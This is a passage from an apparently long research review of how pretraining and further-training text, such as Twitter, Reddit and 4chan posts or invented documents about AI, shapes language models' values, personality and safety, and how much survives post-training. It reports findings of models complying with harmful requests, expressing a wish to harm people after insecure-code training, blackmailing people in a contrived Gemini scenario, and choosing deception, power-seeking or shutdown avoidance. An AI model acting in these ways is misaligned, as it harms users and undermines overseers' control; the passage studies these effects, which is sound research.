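The added documents made up only about 1% of the text, so a small amount of content can have a large effect on a model's stated choices, at least when it closely matches the situations in the test. Tice and colleagues replaced the text they removed with other documents from the same corpus, so the filtered model was trained on as much text as before. But the added documents were synthetic and written in a mix of genres, including research papers, news articles and science fiction, so the experiment cannot show whether a forum post about AI has more influence than a newspaper article about it.

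No published ablation seems to have compared kinds of source by scoring the models' moral judgments. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern, but it compares models before and after post-training, not models trained on different text. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) compares kinds of text, but it measures personality rather than moral judgments, and describes a model trained on mathematics as a "Polite Lecturer". It also gave existing models further training, so their earlier training data could also have affected the scores.

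Researchers could begin to fill this gap without training new models. One of the 25 corpora used by Magnusson and colleagues is Dolma without its Reddit data, and they have released the models trained on both this version and the full one. Small base models may not answer moral questions reliably, but researchers could still compare the probabilities each assigns to opposing verdicts on the same quarrel. With three runs of each large model, they could also check whether any difference was larger than chance would produce.

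## Further training on social media posts

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers instead train an existing model to predict additional text. They have used this method, called continual pretraining, to measure how social media posts affect a model's political answers, personality scores and safety. The results are harder to interpret than those of training from scratch, because any further training can disturb what the model has already learned, including how to refuse harmful requests. To show that the posts caused a change, researchers need a comparison model trained further on the same amount of other text.

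### Partisan posts and partisan news

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They collected six corpora of similar size, three of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three of posts from Reddit forums (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). They filtered out potentially hateful text and trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. They tested the models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with a social scale and an economic scale that each run from −10 to 10.

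The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were further trained on, though most shifts were small. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. Its economic score changed less with Reddit posts (0.61) than with news (0.90). Feng and colleagues suggest that people on social media argue more about cultural issues, while news outlets report more on the economy. If so, the difference comes from the topics and not from whether the writing is casual or edited.

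Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a much larger shift than the averages show. That six-point change alone would make the average size of the shifts for the three Reddit corpora at least 2.0, so the reported 1.60 probably includes shifts in opposite directions that partly cancel out.

Training unrelated to politics can also change a model's political score. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both versions' political answers changed substantially but in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. Feng and colleagues' result is more convincing because opposite kinds of text generally produced opposite shifts.

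The text also affected how well the models detected hate speech after Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for that task. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning ones scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the first version scored 85.1 and the second 86.9.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

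Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known recent experiment. Their paper, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, which they have since revised, takes its name from a popular term for the supposed effects of trivial online content on people. They gave further training to Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models, all of which had already been through post-training.

Xing and colleagues drew the training text from a million public Twitter posts. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and training went through the text three times. They then trained every model, including the originals, on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, so this last step cannot explain the differences between the models.

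They measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that scores each trait from 0 to 100. The psychopathy scores attracted particular attention.

| Model | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Xing and colleagues emphasise that junk posts raised Llama's score by 36 points more than control posts did. But the control posts alone raised it by 37.5 points, so about half of the total increase occurred without any short, popular posts. The control posts were also from Twitter and therefore largely casual writing, although about one in seven was an exact duplicate, so some may have come from bots or advertisers.

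The jump is also specific to one model. Across all four models, the junk scores exceed the control scores by a total of 46 points, and Llama accounts for 36 of them. Training Qwen3 4B on junk posts lowered its psychopathy score from 21.5 to 2.1.

Llama's score did not rise steadily with the share of junk either. It was 39.3 when junk made up a fifth of the text, 29.4 at half and 74.1 at four-fifths. As a second way of sorting posts, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label them as high-quality or junk. With these labels, Llama scored 25.8 after training on only high-quality posts and 46.1 after only junk, but just 9.3 when four-fifths of the posts were junk. The researchers give a single score for each mixture, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance.

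### What a personality test measures in a model

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduced TRAIT in 2024, a test with about 8,000 questions on eight traits. Five are the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The others are narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the dark triad. The test expands statements from two short questionnaires for people into a wide range of everyday situations. A question in this style might describe finding a sister's diary and include reading it aloud at dinner as a possible response. The score for each trait is the percentage of answers that express it.

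Describing situations to a model avoids some of the problems with asking it about itself. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) points out that models' answers to human questionnaires depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the questions. Models' self-descriptions also predict their behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found this in 12 open models, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same for 25 models, even when the situations closely matched the self-descriptive statements.

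These mismatches could arise because psychologists designed the questionnaires for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things that models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers still correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

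These findings do not apply directly to TRAIT, which has the model choose a response to a situation rather than describe itself. But the model still only picks a written answer, and its choice can depend heavily on its instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a specially trained model that scored low on all three dark traits until the researchers added one invented word to its instructions, which raised all three scores almost to the top of the scale. A TRAIT score therefore describes the persona a model presents in a particular context, and that persona may be very different in another.

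Llama's other scores make "psychopath" a doubtful description of the junk-trained model. Its conscientiousness hardly changed, at 89.2 before training, 89.5 after control posts and 89.8 after junk, which suggests that the model was not answering at random. The dark traits did not all change in the same direction, since the control posts lowered narcissism from 33.5 to 21.9 but raised psychopathy.

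The psychopathy score also did not track the model's compliance with harmful requests. Xing and colleagues measured this with AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated the model's replies, with higher scores meaning more harmful compliance. Llama scored 61.4 before the further training, 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the junk posts. After an equal mix of the two, it scored 89.0, about the same as after junk alone, even though its psychopathy score fell to 29.4 with that mix.

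### Style, length, popularity or any further training

At least five explanations could account for the harm from junk posts: their casual style, brevity, popularity or content, or the tendency of any further training to weaken a model's safety training. Xing and colleagues ran several more comparisons that help distinguish these explanations. The table shows Llama's results on AdvBench and its accuracy on difficult school science questions when it was asked to reason step by step.

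| Text used for further training | AdvBench risk | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 77.2% |
| Long posts | 61.2 | 75.2% |
| Posts with no reactions | 64.8 | 70.7% |
| Long posts with no reactions (control) | 68.0 | 72.1% |
| Popular posts | 71.2 | 54.1% |
| Web pages from C4 | 75.2 | 66.6% |
| Random posts | 83.1 | 66.8% |
| Posts labelled high-quality | 83.8 | 76.6% |
| Posts labelled junk | 84.4 | 67.7% |
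| Short, popular posts (junk) | 88.8 | 57.2% |
| Short posts | 89.8 | 65.2% |

Further training of any kind probably explains part of the loss of safety. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless extra training weakened models' safeguards. In their own study, ordinary web pages raised the risk score by 14 points, more than the long, unpopular posts did. But the junk posts raised it by 27 points with the same number of tokens and the same procedure, so further training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

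For safety, the length of the posts appears to matter more than their popularity. Training on short posts raised the risk score to 89.8 regardless of popularity, while long posts left it unchanged. Popularity made a difference of only about six points. On the science questions, popularity mattered more, making a difference of 16.6 points compared with 10 for length. Models skipped the reasoning in 75% of their wrong answers after training on junk posts, and in 30% after training on posts that were merely short.

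These comparisons may be quite noisy. Training on random posts produced a higher risk score than training on either popular posts or posts with no reactions. That would make sense only if posts with a few reactions produced higher scores than both, or if scores varied considerably between training runs.

The experiment gives little reason to blame casual style. All the posts came from the same platform, so a style common to Twitter cannot explain why the junk did more harm than the control. The long posts were probably casual too, and they did not raise the risk score. However, none of the comparison models was trained on only edited text. C4 contains blogs and forum pages as well as news, so its result does not show what the same amount of journalism would have done.

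Xing and colleagues could not separate content from length and popularity. The junk posts had about three times as much negative sentiment as the control posts, according to a classifier. They also used words such as "I" and "me" about four times as often and scored higher for anger and insults. A model trained on them might therefore have learned from hostile people rather than from short sentences. Xing and colleagues did find evidence against two simpler explanations, since the junk posts had about as varied a vocabulary as the control posts and contained fewer duplicates.

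For psychopathy, the causes are much less clear, because Xing and colleagues do not give trait scores for the models trained on C4, on random posts, or on posts selected by length or popularity alone. The amount of training cannot explain the gap between 39.7 and 75.7, because the two models were trained on the same number of tokens with the same procedure. But the earlier rise from 2.2 to 39.7 could have come from casual writing, something in those particular posts, or further training on almost any text.

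The damage also depends on how much each training step changes the model. With steps a tenth as large, Llama's score on a test of finding information in long texts fell from 93.9 to 87.6 after training on junk posts, instead of to 71.0. A developer who trained a model in small steps, with posts making up a small part of a varied corpus, might see much less harm.

### Forum posts and office emails

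No independent team seems to have repeated the Brain Rot experiment with the same personality test. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues made the closest attempt in 2026, in *The Moltbook Files*. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 14B on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts, and another copy on the same number of posts from Reddit. They did this at three strengths, each with more passes through the text and larger changes to the model than the last.

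TruthfulQA measures truthfulness with questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy on it fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1% after training on Moltbook posts, and to about 21% after Reddit posts at every strength. Whether people or machines had written the posts made little difference.

Another model rated the answers to open-ended questions for alignment, or roughly how well they fit human values. The original model scored 93.1 out of 100. After training on Reddit posts, it scored 92.5 at the lowest strength, 75.0 at the middle and 86.9 at the highest. The middle score's margin of error is about 17 points, so it could reflect a few very bad answers. Brach and colleagues conclude that training on either site carries some risk of misalignment. But they did not train a model on books or news, so their results fit equally well with the idea that this much further training on any text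 would make the model less truthful.

*Experiences Build Characters* tested office emails and included edited text for comparison. It gave the base version of Llama 3 8B further training on 11 combinations of sources from the Pile, using about 69 million tokens for each. One combination consisted of the Enron emails and two technical forums, and others contained old books, court opinions or scientific papers. This is a rare test of private text, but it does not separate the effects of the emails from those of the forum posts.

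The models then rated 1,000 statements about themselves on a scale from 1 to 5. The model trained on emails and forums scored 2.84 for openness and 3.08 for agreeableness, compared with 3.12 and 3.03 for the model trained on old books. Across all the models and traits, average scores ranged only from 2.75 to 3.46.

These scores may not measure personality. Choosing at random among five answers gives an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Before the extra training, the model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44, so its answers were hard to distinguish from random guesses. A base model has not learned to answer questions about itself, so the lack of a clear difference between emails and books is only weak evidence that private text has no effect.

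### Correcting a model afterwards

Xing and colleagues also tried to undo the effects of the junk posts on Llama. They increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which gave the model almost five times as many tokens as the junk contained. This helped, but the model still scored 17.4 points worse than the original on AdvBench, and its accuracy on the science questions was still 17.3 points lower. Training it on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages from C4 helped less. Neither dataset specifically taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so a company's full safety training might repair more of the damage. Xing and colleagues do not report whether the psychopathy score recovered.

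The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues seems to be evidence for the opposite, because models pretrained partly on 4chan text were easier to make polite afterwards.

Their explanation is that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts in those models, so suppressing it does less damage. If a model represents toxicity as a direction v in its internal activity and some unrelated concept as a direction u, both of length one, then pushing the activity away from toxicity by an amount α changes the reading for the other concept by

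−α(v · u)

If the overlap v · u is 0.8, a push of 10 units away from toxicity also shifts the other concept by 8. If the overlap is 0.5, it shifts it by only 5. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, the largest overlap must be at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This minimum is 0.43 for the 12 patterns and four dimensions in Li and colleagues' toy model, but training can still determine which concepts overlap most.

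Some evidence from the larger models supports this explanation. Li and colleagues found that about 11 of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction were toxic in the model trained with 4chan posts, compared with about 6 in the clean model. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of either the Pile or C4 made models worse at recognising toxicity.

The evidence that 4chan text makes a model harder to misuse is weaker. Li and colleagues attacked their models with prompts that a computer program had optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. They used only 200 prompts, so the 7.5-point difference with strong steering could easily be due to chance.

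The two experiments are compatible. In both, the posts made models behave worse at first. Li and colleagues found a benefit only after a correction aimed at toxicity or at people's preferences, and almost none after training on ordinary instruction examples. Xing and colleagues tried only general instruction examples and additional ordinary text, so their results do not show how the junk-trained model would have responded to a targeted correction.

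The order of training also differed. Li and colleagues' models were trained on 4chan posts alongside a larger amount of cleaner text, before any safety training. Llama was trained on Twitter posts after its safety training, with nothing else mixed in. The same forum comments could therefore be helpful in pretraining but harmful when added to a finished assistant. To test this directly, researchers could train one model on the posts during pretraining and another on the same posts after post-training, then apply the same safety training to both.

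## How much of pretraining survives later training

Few people talk to a base model, because the assistants that companies release have also gone through post-training. If post-training alone determined a model's values, the choice of forums, blogs or newspapers for the corpus would have little effect on them. If post-training mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, the people who wrote the corpus have a lasting influence. The damage from junk posts remained after training on 50,000 instruction examples, and OLMo 2's base model already leaned left before post-training, but neither result shows how much of an assistant's character comes from the corpus.

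### One speaker out of many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. A model that learns to predict the text of many writers becomes able to imitate many speakers, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, the model is like an author, and users talk to one of the author's characters.

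Some odd fine-tuning results fit this account. Training a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks can lead it to generate text expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so this training makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious speaker. When users in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the broader change does not occur. Other researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls this misbehaviour and also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

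In its strictest form, the theory treats post-training as evidence about who is speaking. If P(k) is the weight that pretraining gives to persona k, then after training on a set of answers

P(k | answers) ∝ P(k) × P(answers | k)

where the last term is the probability that persona k would have written those answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patient advisers have only 1% of the weight after pretraining, and that each training answer is three times as likely to come from a patient adviser as from anyone else. After ten answers, the odds in favour of the adviser are 3¹⁰ to 99, or about 600 to 1. A voice's share of the corpus then hardly affects whether training selects it. But ten patient answers about spreadsheets reveal nothing about diaries. If the model has to judge a man who read his sister's diary aloud, it must rely on what patient advisers in the corpus tended to think about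 such things.

Marks and colleagues consider this strict form somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a dice puzzle or asked for help poisoning a city's water. It wrote the side of the coin that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's output even where the Assistant was not speaking, which is harder to explain if training only selects a character. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, although they did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

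### The case for later training

The opposite view is that post-training sets a model's values almost from scratch. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks and answers. Throughout training, they tested the models with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic.

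Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the model came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of that training. Training it on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point, but raised that of an answer supporting immigration by 15. The same base model gave different answers on immigration depending on which comparatively small set of examples it was trained on.

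Preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed almost the same values. When they built a dataset with clear differences in values, preference training did change the models' stances. They say this stage "rarely" realigns values, which may be too strong, because one of the three training methods they tried raised support on climate change by 27 points even with the standard data.

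The speed of these changes is compatible with persona selection, since choosing among characters that a model can already imitate should also be quick. A neutral answer also may not reflect a new value. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model that copies this habit may still favour one side in tasks other than answering direct questions. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their results show that fine-tuning matters but not how much the pretraining text does.

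Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. It fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Google's usual examples but skipping the reinforcement learning that the released models went through. On tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming, these versions scored much like the released models. For Gemini, then, most of the behaviour in these tests comes from pretraining and fine-tuning together.

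In a follow-up, Google DeepMind tried to separate the effects of pretraining and later training on three of Gemini's undesirable habits: blackmailing people in a contrived scenario, doubting that the year is 2026, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, varying only which model supplied the answers. Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the ones used for Olmo 3. Distress depended much less on the source of the answers. Olmo 3's base model showed less distress after training on the same examples, which suggests that Gemini's pretraining contributed.

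Two of the three habits therefore came mainly from fine-tuning. But the examples in this experiment came from other language models, which had learned from human writing, so a blogger may still influence an assistant through the answers of an older model trained on the blog.

### The same preferences on different base models

A better way to measure what pretraining contributes is to change the base model and keep the later training the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Developers make a reward model by retraining an existing language model to score answers according to human preferences, then use those scores to train an assistant.

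Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to each of 54 prompts. Half the prompts were like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists class as agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words for communion, such as "love" and "friends".

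When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

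The difference was already present before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of these words, and found the same pattern in the base and post-trained versions. They also compared 21 pairs of post-trained Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. In every pair, Llama leaned more towards "freedom" and Gemma more towards "love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

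A standard result in the theory of reward training shows why such a difference can last. If training pursues reward while penalising departures from the base model, the best possible tuned model is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y after prompt x, and r is the reward. β sets the balance between increasing the reward and staying close to the base model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model's probabilities remain in the formula as a factor.

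Suppose two models can answer only "love" or "freedom". Model A starts out answering "love" 80% of the time, and Model B starts out answering "freedom" 80% of the time. If β is 1 and a shared reward model gives "freedom" 1 point and "love" none, training multiplies the weight of "freedom" by e, about 2.72. Model A's weights become 0.8 for "love" and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for "freedom". Dividing each by their sum gives about 60% "love" and 40% "freedom".

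| Training | Model A: love / freedom | Model B: love / freedom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% |
| Shared reward of 1 for "freedom" | 60% / 40% | 8% / 92% |
| Shared reward of 5 for "freedom" | 3% / 97% | 0.2% / 99.8% |
| Reward of 1 for the word each base model prefers | 92% / 8% | 8% / 92% |

A shared reward moves both models in the same direction, but Model A's odds of saying "love" stay 16 times Model B's, however large the reward. A strong reward makes this difference very hard to see but doesn't remove it. If each developer builds the reward model on its own base model, the reward can inherit the base model's preference, as in the last row. Training then strengthens a preference that it might have corrected.

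Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models to test whether enough human preference data would remove the difference. In each comparison, they trained models with different bases on the same preference data. The last row of the table describes models that other researchers trained.

| Base models | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed, then stopped narrowing a third of the way through |
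| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a method that preserves more of the base model | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

Preference data can overcome a bias from the base model, but the amount needed depends on the model and probably on the training method. The experiments started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the gap could come from the companies' own fine-tuning, although the base versions already differed. One-word answers are a narrow measure of values. A reward model that prefers "freedom" to "love" as the greatest thing ever might still score advice about a family quarrel sensibly.

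The study shows that pretraining left a lasting difference between Llama and Gemma, but nobody outside Meta and Google can trace it to particular writing because neither company has published its corpus. Gemma's might contain more family blogs or Llama's more political argument, but the cause could equally be the filters, machine-written training text or the design of the models.

### Traits that appear early

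Olmo 3's corpus is public, and its developers also released copies of the model saved during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 17 of these copies, all from the seven-billion-parameter version, to find out when a model begins to represent four character traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), impoliteness and humour.

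A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character named Alex who had the trait, or its opposite, and let the model continue the story. One prompt had Alex find a neighbour's lost wallet. Another model discarded continuations that made no sense or failed to show the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity in the two kinds of story:

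v = h₊ − h₋

The researchers tested a vector by adding it to the model's activity while the model wrote, then measuring how much more often the trait appeared.

The first usable trait vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from these early copies of the model also worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced the model's representation of the traits. Their directions did change, however, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. That is far above the near-zero similarity expected of random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but well below the 1 of identical directions. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results.

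Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They found that post-training made some traits harder to bring out. Fine-tuning on polite example answers weakened impoliteness, but evil and sycophancy weakened only with preference training.

For values, how strongly a model expresses a trait may matter most, since a model can represent cruelty without being cruel. The vectors show that Olmo 3 learned very early to write as different kinds of people, which supports the first half of the persona account. They don't show which kind it would write as without steering. Nor do they show which documents taught it to do this, because the first few billion tokens already mixed blogs, forums, news and academic papers.

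### Adding values during pretraining

Researchers can test whether values from pretraining last by deliberately instilling them. Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining data, which changed how often their base models chose harmful actions. They then gave every model the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and instructed each one to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the first set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

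The documents still worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. Without the special instruction, the model that had read about good behaviour throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model that read about a tenth as many of these documents, only at the end, did so 15.2% of the time. Documents about bad behaviour made the base model worse, but after post-training it unexpectedly did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiment, in which toxic posts made a model easier to correct.

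However, this was a weak test of whether post-training can undo the effects of pretraining, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power and avoiding shutdown. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents in March 2026 on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on good behaviour still did best and the copy trained on bad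 behaviour did worst, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document usually led to similar behaviour, and on one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

This result limits what anyone can infer from a model's stated choices, but it does not show that pretraining has no effect. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing matters. They trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's corpus. For about 10% of the documents, another language model wrote short first-person comments in the voice of an assistant guided by a written list of principles. A typical comment had 53 tokens, so the comments made up only about 0.55% of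 the training text. Half of the commented text came from documents that a classifier labeled harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless ones.

Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only at its end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained on them throughout made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only at the end. For smaller models trained on less text, the difference was only about four points. The larger model with early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas models without early comments ranked learning and creativity highest. Neither adding comments late nor filtering out the harmful documents improved choices in the dilemmas, but late comments did make a model better at resisting users who tried to trick it into harmful answers.

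Tice and colleagues found little advantage in starting early, but their test questions were closer to the training documents. The two studies would be consistent if documents added late can teach a model what to choose in familiar situations, while earlier exposure helps it apply the same values elsewhere. OpenAI's result also fits this explanation, although its model went through a kind of training the other two studies did not use.

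Even the early comments depended partly on post-training for their benefits. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice as the comments. The benefits shrank when they used conversations in other voices. The model had learned about a speaker with certain values during pretraining, but fine-tuning had to connect that speaker to the assistant. This supports the persona account more directly than the evidence from reward models does, and also shows why neither stage alone explains the benefits.

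Values from documents can also fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 2,500 invented documents that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible. The model scored 76.8% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The documents contained far more text, so the difference may not be due to their form. After another 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The values may have faded because, in the main experiment, the model was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents. In a separate experiment, documents worked better when they described compassion as a trait of AI assistants.

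Anthropic combines several of these methods for Claude: documents that reflect its written principles, example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. It reports that each method reduces misbehaviour on tests that differ from the training.

### Whether resemblance decides whose writing counts

Unlike most human writing, the documents in these pretraining experiments either describe AI systems or are written in the voice of one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether text about ordinary people can change an assistant, and which people have the most effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on thousands of short machine-written stories in which one person asks another for help and no AI appears.

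In one experiment, helpers in only 100 of the 6,000 stories gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In another experiment, helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator's description of their hands and posture suggested that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, Kimi K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after training on stories that suggested enjoyment, and 16% after those that suggested dislike. Casual writing is full of such hints, because people seldom state their values when they are, for example, complaining about a brother.

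To find out whose habits an assistant picks up, the researchers put two kinds of character in the same set of stories. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn. Afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Whether a character gave or sought help mattered less than its manners. When both characters were polite, the assistant adopted the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%.

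Social standing also mattered, even when it played no part in the plot. Some helpers owned a cup or sweatshirt from a university such as Yale, and others had one from a less prestigious university. The assistant adopted the first group's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the second group's in 21.7%. Moral opinions also transferred. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first and the others argued for people alive today, 54.8% of GPT-4.1's answers favoured future generations. When universities were assigned at random, 27.5% did. This resembles Santurkar and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's feedback-trained models expressed opinions closest to those of educated and wealthy Americans.

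If the same effect operates in pretraining, a writer's influence on the assistant depends on more than the number of tokens they wrote. Suppose 80% of a forum's text is dismissive and 20% is helpful, and that we can weight each kind by its adoption rate, 10% for dismissive text and 50% for helpful text. The dismissive text then has a weight of 80 × 0.1 = 8 and the helpful text 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the helpful fifth has more influence than the rest. Relative to their share of the corpus, professionals who give careful advice in print might therefore have more influence than the millions of people who post casually about their lives.

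Writing that sounds like an assistant would keep more of its influence, whether it is casual or edited. A stranger who patiently explains on a forum why it was wrong to read a sibling's diary aloud sounds more like an assistant than a newspaper columnist who mocks both siblings. Filters may already strengthen this effect, since the classifier for Olmo 3's corpus favours pages that resemble chatbot conversations and helpful Reddit answers.

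The effect is probably weaker in a real corpus. The stories were artificial, and often thousands of them showed the same trait. Most of the experiments fine-tuned finished assistants. When the researchers trained a base model on stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text, the habits transferred much more weakly. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had little more effect than stories about people, so a character's resemblance to the assistant seems to depend more on how it behaves than on whether it is a machine. *Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona account, because a story about someone else gives no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and pretraining text is unlikely to contain a character who answers prohibitions with facts about bees.

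When the researchers instructed the same models to be dismissive, the models mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit instead. They had learned both habits and produced the one that matched the character they were playing. Writers who sound nothing like an assistant may therefore have little effect on how it usually behaves, but much more on how it behaves when a user persuades it to play someone else.

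## What opt-outs and open licences take out of a corpus

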